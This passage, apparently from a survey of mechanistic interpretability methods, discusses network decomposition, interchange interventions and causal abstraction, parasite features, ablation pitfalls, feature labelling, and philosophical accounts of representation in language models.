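It is also unclear whether the units VPD finds are unique. Across runs with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a component and its closest match was 0.48 for write vectors, 0.52 for read vectors, and 0.28 for whole components, which must match in both. Per-layer transcoders with their usual training reached 0.81. Such low agreement makes it hard to call any one set of components *the* mechanisms of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be a space of equally good decompositions, and question whether "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

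### Whether a network separates into parts

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask when a classifier can be divided into meaningful parts. They make one copy of the network for each class and remove half the neurons or channels from each copy. The class whose copy gives the highest score is the combined answer. They count the division as successful if it meets three conditions:

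- The combined answer differs from the original network's on at most 10 per cent of the inputs that the network finds hardest to classify. They use the fifth of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest class scores.
- No two copies overlap by more than 0.5, where overlap is the number of units they share divided by the number that either uses.
- Every copy loses at least 30 per cent of its units.

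A small version of the language model BERT met all three conditions when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. The combined answer differed on 5.2 per cent of the hard inputs, and the largest overlap was 0.36. The same model failed on news articles in four classes, where disagreement was 21 per cent. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed in every configuration tested. The paper claims that language models largely pass and vision models often fail, but its evidence for language models is one success in two tasks.

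The success is also weaker evidence of separate parts than it appears. Two random halves of a network share a quarter of its units and together use three quarters, so their overlap is about 0.33. BERT's copies were therefore about as distinct as random halves. The result shows that half the neurons are enough for each class, but not that different classes rely on different neurons. The overlap condition does rule out using nearly the same smaller network for every class. A standard pruning method that removes individual weights produced such a solution. Its copies disagreed with the original on only 1 per cent of hard inputs, but they overlapped by 0.99.

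The failures are not conclusive either. Lee and colleagues suggest that vision models spread information about each class over many shared features, but their method can only keep or remove whole neurons or channels. In the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied, some tasks that looked inseparable neuron by neuron became partly separable after a rotation. So an image classifier could fail a test on whole neurons or channels and still divide into components that cut across its neurons, as VPD's do.

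## Testing whether the network uses the structure found

Ablating a latent or a weight component shows whether the output depends on it. Researchers often want to claim more, for example that a network answers "2 + 3 + 4 =" by adding the first two numbers and then adding the third. They test such a claim with an interchange intervention, which copies part of an activation from one run of the network into another.

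### Swapping a partial sum

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as an algorithm with named variables. Here the algorithm computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. The researcher then picks the part of the activations that should hold S and runs the network on two inputs. The base input is 2 + 3 + 4, where S is 5 and the answer is 9. The source input is 5 + 1 + 7, where S is 6 and the answer is 13. While the network processes the base input, the researcher replaces the chosen part of the activations with its value from the source run. If the network uses S as the algorithm does, it should now answer 6 + 4 = 10.

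If the network ignored the copied part, the answer would stay at 9. If the copied part held all the network's information about the input, the answer would be 13. An answer of 10 is what we would expect if the part held the sum of the first two numbers, but a part that held the sum of the *last* two would also give 10, because 2 + (1 + 7) = 10. A second swap, with 5 + 1 + 2 as the source, can distinguish these hypotheses, since the first still predicts 10 and the second predicts 5.

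Researchers therefore test thousands of pairs, making the same swap in the network and the algorithm each time. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the two give the same answer. The score needs a baseline because, if half of the swaps leave the algorithm's answer unchanged, an intervention that does nothing to an accurate network scores 0.5.

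### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two agree in this way for every base, every source and every choice of variables to swap. This version, which researchers test in practice, only uses values that some real input produces. The original definition, by Beckers and Halpern, is stricter and also covers other interventions.

Whether the two agree depends on the alignment map, the function that says which part of the activations corresponds to which variable. The map φ turns an activation into a new list of equally many numbers. The researcher swaps the entries assigned to S, and the inverse map turns the result back into an activation:

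new activation = φ⁻¹(entries for S from φ(source), other entries from φ(base))

The simplest map assigns whole neurons to variables without transforming the activation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores S along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and c along (−0.8, 0.6), and later layers output the sum of the two readings. The base activation is (−0.2, 6.4) and the source activation is (−2, 9). Copying the first neuron from source to base gives an answer of 9.36, and copying the second gives 12.64. The correct answer is 10, and both copies miss it because each neuron holds a mixture of S and c. A rotation that turns the two directions into axes lets the researcher change the reading for S from 5 to 6 without changing c. The new activation is (0.4, 7.2), which gives 10.

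Each kind of map relies on an assumption. Mapping variables to single neurons assumes that neurons are the network's units, and using a rotation assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace. A nonlinear map can fit any curved arrangement.

Researchers rarely know the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, finds one by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the rotation until the swapped runs produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. Because the method trains the map on the same quantity that the test measures, a flexible enough map might pass whatever the network does. In the Jacobian-lens swaps described earlier, by contrast, the researchers had fixed their directions before the test.

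### Why a perfect map always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this worry is justified. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
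- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable a place in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

If these conditions hold and the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network.

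The addition example shows how the proof builds the map. Because each activation still determines the whole input, the map can write a code number for the complete input into every entry of its output. For the base, every entry, including the one for S, contains the code for "2 + 3 + 4". After the swap, the entry for S contains the code for "5 + 1 + 7", while the others still contain the code for "2 + 3 + 4". No ordinary input produces such a mismatched list, so the inverse map can send it to any activation. In the proof, the inverse map sends the list to an activation for which the network answers 10.

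Suppose a researcher prefers the algorithm that adds the last two numbers first. With 5 + 1 + 2 as the source, the inverse map then sends the mismatched list to an activation for which the network outputs 5. The network is unchanged, and the map computes the answer, like a lookup table with one line for every possible swap. There are only countably many mismatched lists but uncountably many activations for each answer, so every list can have its own activation and the map stays invertible.

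The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding error, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations. In a small trained network, they found no two identical activations among 1.28 million inputs. But the theorem proves only that a map exists. It doesn't guarantee that training could find the map from a limited number of examples, or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others.

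### Fitting algorithms to networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility. Their nonlinear maps are small reversible networks, and adding layers makes them more flexible.

One task gives a network four items and asks whether the two pairs are both equal or both unequal. For A, A, B, C the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is no. A network with three layers of 16 neurons learned this almost perfectly. One algorithm for the task compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. When the map between the network and this algorithm was a rotation, the algorithm fitted the earlier layers well and the third much worse, which would suggest that the network holds the two comparisons early on. With a nonlinear map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparisons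 were held. The most flexible map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give 50.

They also tested models on completing "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names recur. Of four Pythia language models, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But a nonlinear map reached 100 per cent on all four when their weights were still random. In the largest model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

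These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because interchange intervention accuracy is measured only on runs with a swap. In those runs, the inverse map determines what the later layers receive, and it can produce an activation that leads to the right name. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the network gives its usual wrong answer.

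The most informative experiment uses networks whose algorithm is known. Given three pairs of items, the network must decide whether the items match in the middle pair and in at least one other pair. One algorithm, "and-or-and", checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then accepts if either check succeeds. The other, "and-or", checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, then accepts if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the variables of "and-or-and" in its second layer and another to hold those of "and-or", then fitted both algorithms to each network at that layer.

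| Algorithm in the network | Rotation, right algorithm | Rotation, wrong algorithm | Nonlinear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-or-and | about 1 | about 0.75 | close to 1 |
| And-or | about 1 | about 0.65 | about 1 |

An intervention with no effect would score about 0.5 here. With rotations, the right algorithm scored higher than the wrong one, though the wrong one still scored above chance. With the nonlinear map, the scores did not distinguish the two.

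Not every fit succeeded. In the four-item task, an algorithm that copies the first item stayed near 50 per cent with every map. When trained on 1,000 swaps instead of 1.28 million, the nonlinear map fitted them almost perfectly. It had evidently learned a lookup table for those swaps, but it was too small to hold one for the full set.

Interventions may share the weakness of probes, which can read out variables that the network never uses, even though interventions measure the effect on the network's own output. If the map from activations to variables can learn the task, a successful swap may show only that the activations contain enough information about the input and that the later layers can produce every answer, which is true of nearly every network.

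### Three ways to restrict the map

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. The experiment with known algorithms supports this, and in the largest Pythia model the accuracy of a rotation rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did. However, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. Limiting complexity also excludes real structure if the network stores a variable nonlinearly, as Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks that memorise sequences. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The test is uninformative without a limit, but nobody has a principled way to choose one. Researchers who study probes debated the same problem years earlier and proposed penalising complex probes, plotting accuracy against complexity, and checking whether a probe could also learn arbitrary labels,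 but they never agreed on a standard.

Another remedy is to require the map to work on new inputs. In the main experiments with names, the test sentences were new but reused names from the data used to fit the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the nonlinear map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights but remained perfect on the trained model. The map for the random model had apparently memorised what to do with particular names. This check is easy to run, and it removes the most embarrassing result, which was the map's success on a model with random weights.

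Testing on new inputs can expose memorised answers, but it does not show which algorithm a network uses when a map can learn to imitate several. In the tasks with pairs of items, the items are random lists of numbers, so the test items were new too. The nonlinear map still fitted the random network on more than 80 per cent of swaps, and it fitted one algorithm to a network trained on the other.

A researcher can also justify the restriction by an assumption about how networks store information. Someone with independent reasons to think a network stores a variable linearly may use rotations, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption, so the test cannot be evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues say that the close match between the rotation and the model's progress inclines them towards linear representation, but admit that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument.

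### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps have their own problem, which is that they can make a network appear to use a variable by joining two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output.

Suppose a layer stores the gender of a sentence's subject in one coordinate, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and its grammatical number in another, negative for singular and positive for plural. The choice between "is" and "are" depends only on number. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1). Both correctly lead to "is".

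Another map could have gender as its first entry and number minus gender as its second. The entries are −1 and 0 for the man, and 1 and −2 for the woman. Copying the first entry from the woman's sentence into the man's gives 1 and 0. The inverse map turns these into an activation where gender and number are both 1, so the network outputs "are". Number changes whenever gender does because the swap holds their difference fixed. A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that a feminine subject makes the verb plural, which is false of both English and the network.

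In general, a swap of one entry under a linear map has the form

new activation = base + [r · (source − base)] w

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes. In the example, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1). A rotation must read and write along the same direction of length one, which limits the damage. At 45 degrees between the two coordinates, it would move the man's activation to (0, 0), exactly on the border between singular and plural, and no other angle does better. But if the genders were at −2 and 2, the same rotation would reach (0, 1) and produce the plural. Rotations can therefore create parasite features too, under stricter conditions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove both versions. For linear maps, the two groups of inputs mainly need to be compact and far apart along the first direction, compared with the distance that the output requires along the second.

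They then looked for such features in real models with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation, then applies a general linear map to two of the resulting entries. In Pythia-1B, this map let the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, it let the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether the model labeled the review positive or negative. The Llama test used none of the nouns or adjectives from training, yet the swap still made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other, on average. This result therefore passed the test on new words that had ruled out the result from the random Pythia model.

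The carried one in two-digit addition is a more worrying case than whether a review concerns food, because a researcher might well propose that a model uses it. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11 and one ten carries over, while in 18 + 11 = 29 nothing carries. Copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found one at layer 20 that shifted answers by ten as predicted.

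As a control, Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested whether the same kind of map could make the carry shift the answer by amounts other than ten. It could for every amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. No method of addition carries a seven, so the map's success with ten is poor evidence that the network has a carry variable. When they ablated the plane the map had found, accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, whereas ablating random planes gave an average of 99.12 per cent. The drop is larger than the typical variation among random planes, but far too small for a variable on which correct addition depends, unless other parts of the network made up for the loss.

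Plotting the output across the plane can help with the diagnosis. The researchers moved activations to many points in the plane and recorded the output at each. In a genuine case, where the verb depends on the subject's number, ordinary sentences already lay in the region that produces their own verb form. For the parasite features, the sentences or sums separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other.

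The definition of a parasite feature is less exact than the theorem. Such a feature joins two "causally independent" directions, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues give only sufficient conditions for independence, such as the concepts being unrelated in the training data. Gender and verb number meet that condition in English, but a carry and the tens digit do not, so the case against the carry variable depends on the control, the ablation and the picture. The network may still represent a carry in some other form, perhaps a nonlinear one.

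In an older dispute about a related problem, Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can work through a dormant direction, meaning one that does not vary across ordinary inputs, and called the result an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can use directions that later layers ignore and still be faithful to the network. The steering direction in a parasite feature need not be dormant, so an activation after the swap can look quite normal, and a check for unusual activations could miss it.

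### What an ablation can and cannot show

A swap can succeed without showing that the network uses the structure, so ablation is a natural second test. But later layers can compensate for the ablated part, which can hide its contribution.

Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later head normally adds 1. When a researcher ablates the earlier head, the later one receives a different activation and now adds 3. The total falls from 4 to 3, so the measured effect is 1, although the ablated head contributed 3. Rushing and Nanda observed this kind of compensation in language models, and Hu and colleagues note that its size varies across inputs, so no single correction factor would fix the measurement.

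The researcher can hold the later head at its original output during the ablation. The total then falls to 1, so the ablated head's direct contribution is 3. Ablating both heads lowers the total to 0, which shows that the network has two routes to the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues extend the idea to many parts at once by searching for damaging combinations of weight components. If ablating a single part has a small effect, that part may do nothing, have a substitute, or matter only on inputs outside the test.

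A large effect from removing a part does not show what the part does. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on every input, and a later neuron computes ReLU(x + 5 − 5), where the first 5 comes from the earlier neuron and the −5 is the later neuron's own bias. Setting the earlier neuron to zero turns this into ReLU(x − 5), which outputs zero for every x below 5. This could severely damage the network's performance, even though the earlier neuron carries no information about the input. Replacing that neuron's value with its average would change nothing, because the average is also 5.

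An interchange intervention is a more specific test than either kind of ablation, because the researcher predicts *which* wrong answer the network should give. However, the alignment map may be responsible for that answer. Evidence from both interchange interventions and ablation is stronger, especially when the researcher has not chosen which part of the network to test by training on swapped outputs. Feucht and colleagues, for example, supported their subspace swaps for month arithmetic by also ablating neurons.

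### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort such evidence with the causal ladder of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation. It has three rungs, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The addition example fits it as follows:

| Rung | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe reads a + b from the activation | The partial sum is readable there | The network uses it |
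| Intervention | Swapping that part changes the answers, on average, as predicted | The part can control the answer under the tested conditions | It is the only route, or the usual one |
| Counterfactual | An account of what would have happened on this run if only the partial sum had been different | The partial sum made the difference on this run | The same holds for other inputs |

Most swapping experiments belong on the middle rung, because they show that a part is *sufficient* to change the behaviour. To call the part *necessary*, a researcher also has to show that the behaviour fails without it. To call it *the* mechanism, the researcher has to show that no other part could do the same job. Joshi and colleagues, following Heimersheim and Nanda, suggest testing in both directions. The researcher restores the part in a corrupted run to see whether the right answer returns, then corrupts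 the part in a normal run to see whether the answer is lost.

They place necessity on the top rung because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input. This may seem too strict for a neural network, because researchers can rerun a network on exactly the same text with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Researchers can therefore observe the result of setting given neurons to given values. It is still uncertain whether the new values change only the partial sum, which again depends on the alignment map.

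Joshi and colleagues ask for similar support for claims based on steering. Suppose a vector makes a model more polite. Before concluding that the model has a politeness variable, a researcher should show that the vector also works on other kinds of text, that it does not change unrelated behaviour, and ideally that changes to it combine with the rest of the computation as an algorithm predicts. Parasite features could pass the first check, as the food and entertainment example did with new words, so the last two matter more.

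In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. In a typical case, researchers run a swapping experiment and then claim to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour, or train a probe and then describe the result with a verb implying that the network uses what the probe can read. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use by convention for anything a probe can decode.

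## Deciding what a used structure represents

Even if ablations and swaps show that a network uses a certain direction in its activations, that direction might represent French text, accented letters or just a group of words that tend to come next. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends philosophers' distinction between the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, and the content, which is what it represents. Ablations and swaps test whether the network uses the vehicle. Researchers usually decide the content much less formally, by giving the vehicle a name.

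### Labels from the strongest examples

To label a latent or a neuron, researchers run the network on a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the unit most, and describe what those passages have in common. A language model now usually writes the label.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes how a neuron's activations in BERT, an early Google language model, can seem to encode a single, simple concept when they actually encode something far more complex. The same illusion arises for linear combinations of activations, which correspond to directions that need not line up with any neuron. A clear pattern among the examples that most activate a neuron or direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it as a unit.

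Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the geometry of the activations and to the narrow range of sentences in any one text collection. Suppose sentences about four topics form tight clusters in a plane, with weather at (1, 1), sport at (1, −1), food at (−1, 1) and law at (−1, −1). Projecting these clusters onto an arbitrary direction such as (0.8, 0.6) gives 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4, so the top examples are all about weather. In a collection without weather sentences, the top examples for the same direction are all about sport. Labels written from the two collections would each look convincing but would disagree.

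Top-activating examples also don't show what a unit does when it activates moderately. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the developers of Delphi, a popular labelling tool, got labels that were too narrow when they used only the strongest examples and too broad when they sampled activations uniformly.

Researchers now usually check a label with the automated interpretability tests mentioned earlier, which measure how well it predicts the unit's activity on other text. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four such tests, all of which use a language model as the scorer:

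- In simulation, the scorer uses the label to predict how active the unit is on each token.
- In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the unit.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.
- Purity measures whether the unit's strong activations occur only with the labelled concept.

Average scores were fairly steady, but scores for single features were not. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random sample of activating examples, the ten best-scoring features on simulation, detection or purity overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. On fuzzing, rewording the labels was enough to reshuffle the scores. An average over hundreds of features may therefore be repeatable even though a single feature's score is weak evidence of whether its label is right.

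A scorer can also do well without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents. In passages that activate the latent, the software marks only tokens with at least 30 per cent of the passage's peak activation. In non-activating passages, it marks as many tokens as are active at *any* strength in an average activating passage. These passages therefore have more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9. A rule that only counts marks, and is given the number in non-activating passages, was right 96.9 per cent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the labels were right 83.8 per cent of the time.

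The labels are still informative. Chen removed such cues and had a scoring model simulate activations from either the correct label or a shuffled one, taken from another latent. The simulated activations had an average correlation with the true ones of 0.33 for correct labels and 0.01 for shuffled labels. Chen recommends counting a score as evidence for a label only if it is higher than the score of every rule that ignores labels, and if shuffled labels don't also beat those rules.

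Some methods avoid the written label or test it differently. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes intruder detection, in which a judge must pick out the one passage that does not activate a latent from several that do. Hu and colleagues compared latents with the expert categories of HowNet. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method in which one copy of a language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Accurate rebuilding shows that the description distinguishes this activation from others, but a description can do that without explaining what the activation represents, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without revealing its subject.

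### From a label to content

Even a perfect label would only describe when a unit is active, which doesn't settle what the unit represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed why in the 1980s with an argument known as the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) summarises it. Suppose a state is active whenever an animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever activates it, it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and it can never be wrong. To say that the animal mistook a horse for a dog, we need some other reason for saying that the state represents only dogs.

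The same problem arises for latents. Templeton and colleagues found one in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the evidence about what it represents. The latent is sensitive, because it responds to descriptions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. It is also specific, because it reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present in the input, although other bridges and San Francisco landmarks may activate it weakly. It also affects behaviour. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge.

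Beckmann and Queloz anticipate the objection that any system that predicts text efficiently will contain states that correlate with whatever produced the text. On this view, even a very specific correlation doesn't show that the Golden Gate Bridge latent is *about* the bridge. They answer that the latent also has a causal role, and that training gave it a function. If training kept the latent because it helped to predict text about the Golden Gate Bridge, then a strong response to the Brooklyn Bridge counts as an error.

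The appeal to function addresses the disjunction problem, but the steering experiment gives it limited support. The experiment set the latent to ten times its maximum, a value that never occurs in ordinary use, and a latent that merely promoted words about the bridge could have produced the same answer. The claim about function concerns what the latent did for the network during training, which the experiment did not examine.

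### Structural correspondence

A structural account can start from the relations among many states, instead of attaching content to one unit at a time as labels do. On a map where one centimetre stands for 100 kilometres, the dots for Paris and Lyon are 3.9 centimetres apart and those for Lyon and Marseille 2.8, because the cities are about 390 and 280 kilometres apart. A network's activations for the three city names could form a similar map, with distances in activation space in place of distances on paper.

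A structural correspondence pairs a network's internal states with things outside it so that a relation among the states mirrors a relation among the things. The two relations can be of different kinds. For example, distance between activations might mirror travel time or similarity of climate, and angles around a circle can mirror the order of the months.

If any relation will do, however, such correspondences are trivial. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Take four states with activations 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a single neuron, and pair them with Lyon, Paris, Marseille and Bordeaux in that order. From north to south, the cities run Paris, Lyon, Bordeaux, Marseille. Now define a relation R that holds between one state and another in exactly these cases:

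| R holds from state | to states | because the first city lies north of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Paris) | 1, 4, 3 | Lyon, Bordeaux, Marseille |
| 1 (Lyon) | 4, 3 | Bordeaux, Marseille |
| 4 (Bordeaux) | 3 | Marseille |

The relation R mirrors "lies north of" exactly. In mathematics, a relation is just a set of pairs, so R is as legitimate as "has a higher activation than". The same method makes the four states mirror four planets ordered by size or four sisters ordered by age. This kind of correspondence requires only as many states as things.

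Fixing the relation in advance prevents the researcher from choosing one afterwards to fit the data. If the researcher commits to "has a higher activation than", four states match a given order by chance once in 24 times, and ten states once in about 3.6 million. A linear probe, however, is fitted to the data. With activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, it can put as many as 4,097 vectors in any order, unless they happen to line up in some special way, so only its performance on new examples is evidence of a match.

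A structure can match something too closely for the match to be luck and still leave open what it represents, because countless sets of things share the same structure. For example, a map of four French cities would work equally well for four villages arranged in the same pattern at a thousandth of the distance.

### Churchland, Fodor and Lepore

Philosophers argued about this well before large language models. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), Paul Churchland proposed that positions in a network's activation space capture meaning, so that two concepts are similar if they lie close together. A later sketch of the idea treated each face as a point in a space whose dimensions are properties that matter for recognising faces, such as nose width. Faces that look alike are close together in this space.

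In *Holism* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to the theory that concepts are similar when they have similar positions in the same space. They argued that we would need to know when two people have the same space. That requires the dimensions to mean the same thing in both, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning. Laakso and Cottrell quote the central passage in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998).

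Laakso and Cottrell proposed comparing networks by the distances between their activations instead of by dimensions. They recorded the activations of two networks on the same inputs, calculated the distance between every pair of inputs within each network, and correlated the two lists. If the three pairwise distances between red, yellow and blue are 1, 3 and 2 in one network and 2, 6 and 4 in another, the correlation is 1, even if the second network has three times as many neurons. Rotating, shifting or rescaling either space doesn't change the correlation.

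They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different groups received the colour measurements in different formats, which stood for different sense organs. Distance correlations between networks with the same format were above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different formats were above 0.8 for three of the formats and somewhat lower when the fourth was involved. Changing the number of hidden neurons from three to ten also made little difference. Networks of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another but only 0.23 with the inputs.

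These results show that one can compare two spaces without matching their axes. They are weaker evidence of shared meaning, because all the networks learned the same five labels. Any two networks that merely gather the samples of each colour into one spot, with the five spots roughly equally far apart, will correlate strongly, whatever the labels stand for.

Churchland considered the challenge answered. Fodor and Lepore replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that he had confused neural space with semantic space. In a neural space, each dimension is a neuron, and a position along it is that neuron's level of activity. In a semantic space, each dimension is a property, such as nose width, and a position along it represents how a person takes something to be in that respect. Matching regions across neural spaces may show that two brains are in similar states, but showing that those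 states have similar content requires a further argument.

Fodor and Lepore also ask what gives the dimensions their meaning. If "dog" gets its content from its position along dimensions such as "furry", then "furry" cannot get its content from its relation to "dog". As they understand Churchland, causal contact with the world fixes what the dimensions mean. They then ask why causal contact with dogs could not fix the meaning of "dog" directly, which would make the space unnecessary for explaining that meaning.

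Once someone knows which places two dots on a map stand for, the distances between dots help identify the others. Similarly, a few causal links could settle what some parts of a structure represent, and the structure could supply the remaining content. But structure would then be only part of the theory. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) likewise finds that geometry expresses similarity well but doesn't by itself connect a concept to the world.

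Fodor and Lepore also worry about replacing sameness of meaning with similarity. A man in a coma on his deathbed is in a state similar to being dead, but he is not dead. They argue that similarity always depends on some respect, and a distance does not show which one. Modern comparisons have a related weakness. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that representational similarity analysis, a widely used method that compares systems by the pattern of similarities among their responses, can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism. Suppose one network recognises animals by shape and another by the texture of their coats. If every species in the test photographs has its own shape and its own texture, the two patterns of similarity may agree closely.

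### Correspondences that a system exploits

Most defenders of structural accounts accept that a correspondence is not enough for representation. They usually add that the system must exploit the correspondence, which means that its success at some task depends on how well the internal structure matches the external one (Williams 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*).

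A driver going from Paris to Marseille can use the map in this way. The route through Lyon measures 670 kilometres along the map's straight lines, and the route through Bordeaux measures 1,010. If a printing error moves Lyon so far away that the route through it seems longer, the driver goes through Bordeaux and travels an extra 340 kilometres. The mismatch between the map and the cities' actual positions explains this failure, just as the match explains a driver's success with a good map. Newman's relation R explains neither outcome, because no driver consults it.

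The standard biological example is place cells, neurons in the hippocampus of rats and other mammals. Each cell is most active when the animal is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations excite each other strongly. The connections between cells therefore correspond to the layout of the surroundings. In several models of route planning, the brain finds the shortest way to a goal by running this network while the animal isn't travelling. If these models are right, a rat whose connections matched its surroundings badly would choose worse routes, so the cells would represent places rather than merely react to them.

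Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, divides exploitation into two requirements. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal *relation*. Slight differences in neurons' colour might happen to mirror something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the match must be relevant to the system's success. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain could, by luck, mirror distances between asteroids. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids have nothing to do with how well the frog catches flies.

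The second requirement also rules out many accidental contents of the kind Newman's construction produces. It excludes them on the basis of facts about the task and the environment, so on this view we cannot determine what a structure represents from measurements of activations alone.

### Colours, dates and places in language models

Researchers have found several correspondences between language models' activations and the world. Abdou and colleagues compared activations for colour words in three language models trained on text with a standard space of perceived colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models. Events were ordered by date along the probe's time direction.

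Williams considers two rival explanations of such findings. One is coincidence, since correspondences are so common that this one may have nothing to do with how the model works. The probe's success on names it has not seen counts against pure luck but does not show that the model uses the structure.

The other explanation is harder to exclude. Patterns in text reflect patterns in the world. Writers use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts because both are shades of blue, and they often mention neighbouring cities together. A model might use a match between its activations and these patterns in text. Its activations would then also match the world, but only as a side effect, just as a photocopy of a map matches the country even though the copier only reproduces the map.

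Some evidence suggests that models respond to relations between activations. Merullo and colleagues studied prompts that ask for capital cities and found a vector that changes the predicted answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector on other prompts moved "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams takes this result as a hint that the step from country to capital matters to later processing, which would meet the first requirement. The result does not show whether the step represents a relation between countries and their capitals in the world or between words in text, because "Poland" and "Warsaw" go together in both.

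To tell whether a structure represents the world or patterns in text, a researcher needs cases where the two disagree. Australia's capital is Canberra, but writers may well mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Williams proposes testing two changes to a layer's geometry, one that brings it closer to the real pairs of countries and capitals and one that brings it closer to the pairs that are common in text. The change that improves the model's performance more indicates which match the model uses.

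In 2023, Chen, Gan and colleagues ran part of such a test on locations. When they pushed a model's activation for a city away from the city's true coordinates, the model became clearly worse at naming the country. Pushing it towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. This is better evidence than a probe provides, but they did not make the corresponding change to the match with text, so their result does not rule out the rival explanation.

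### Can a system that sees only text represent the world?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never encountered a coconut and has nothing that connects the signal "coconut" to coconuts. Bender and Koller think language models are in the same position.

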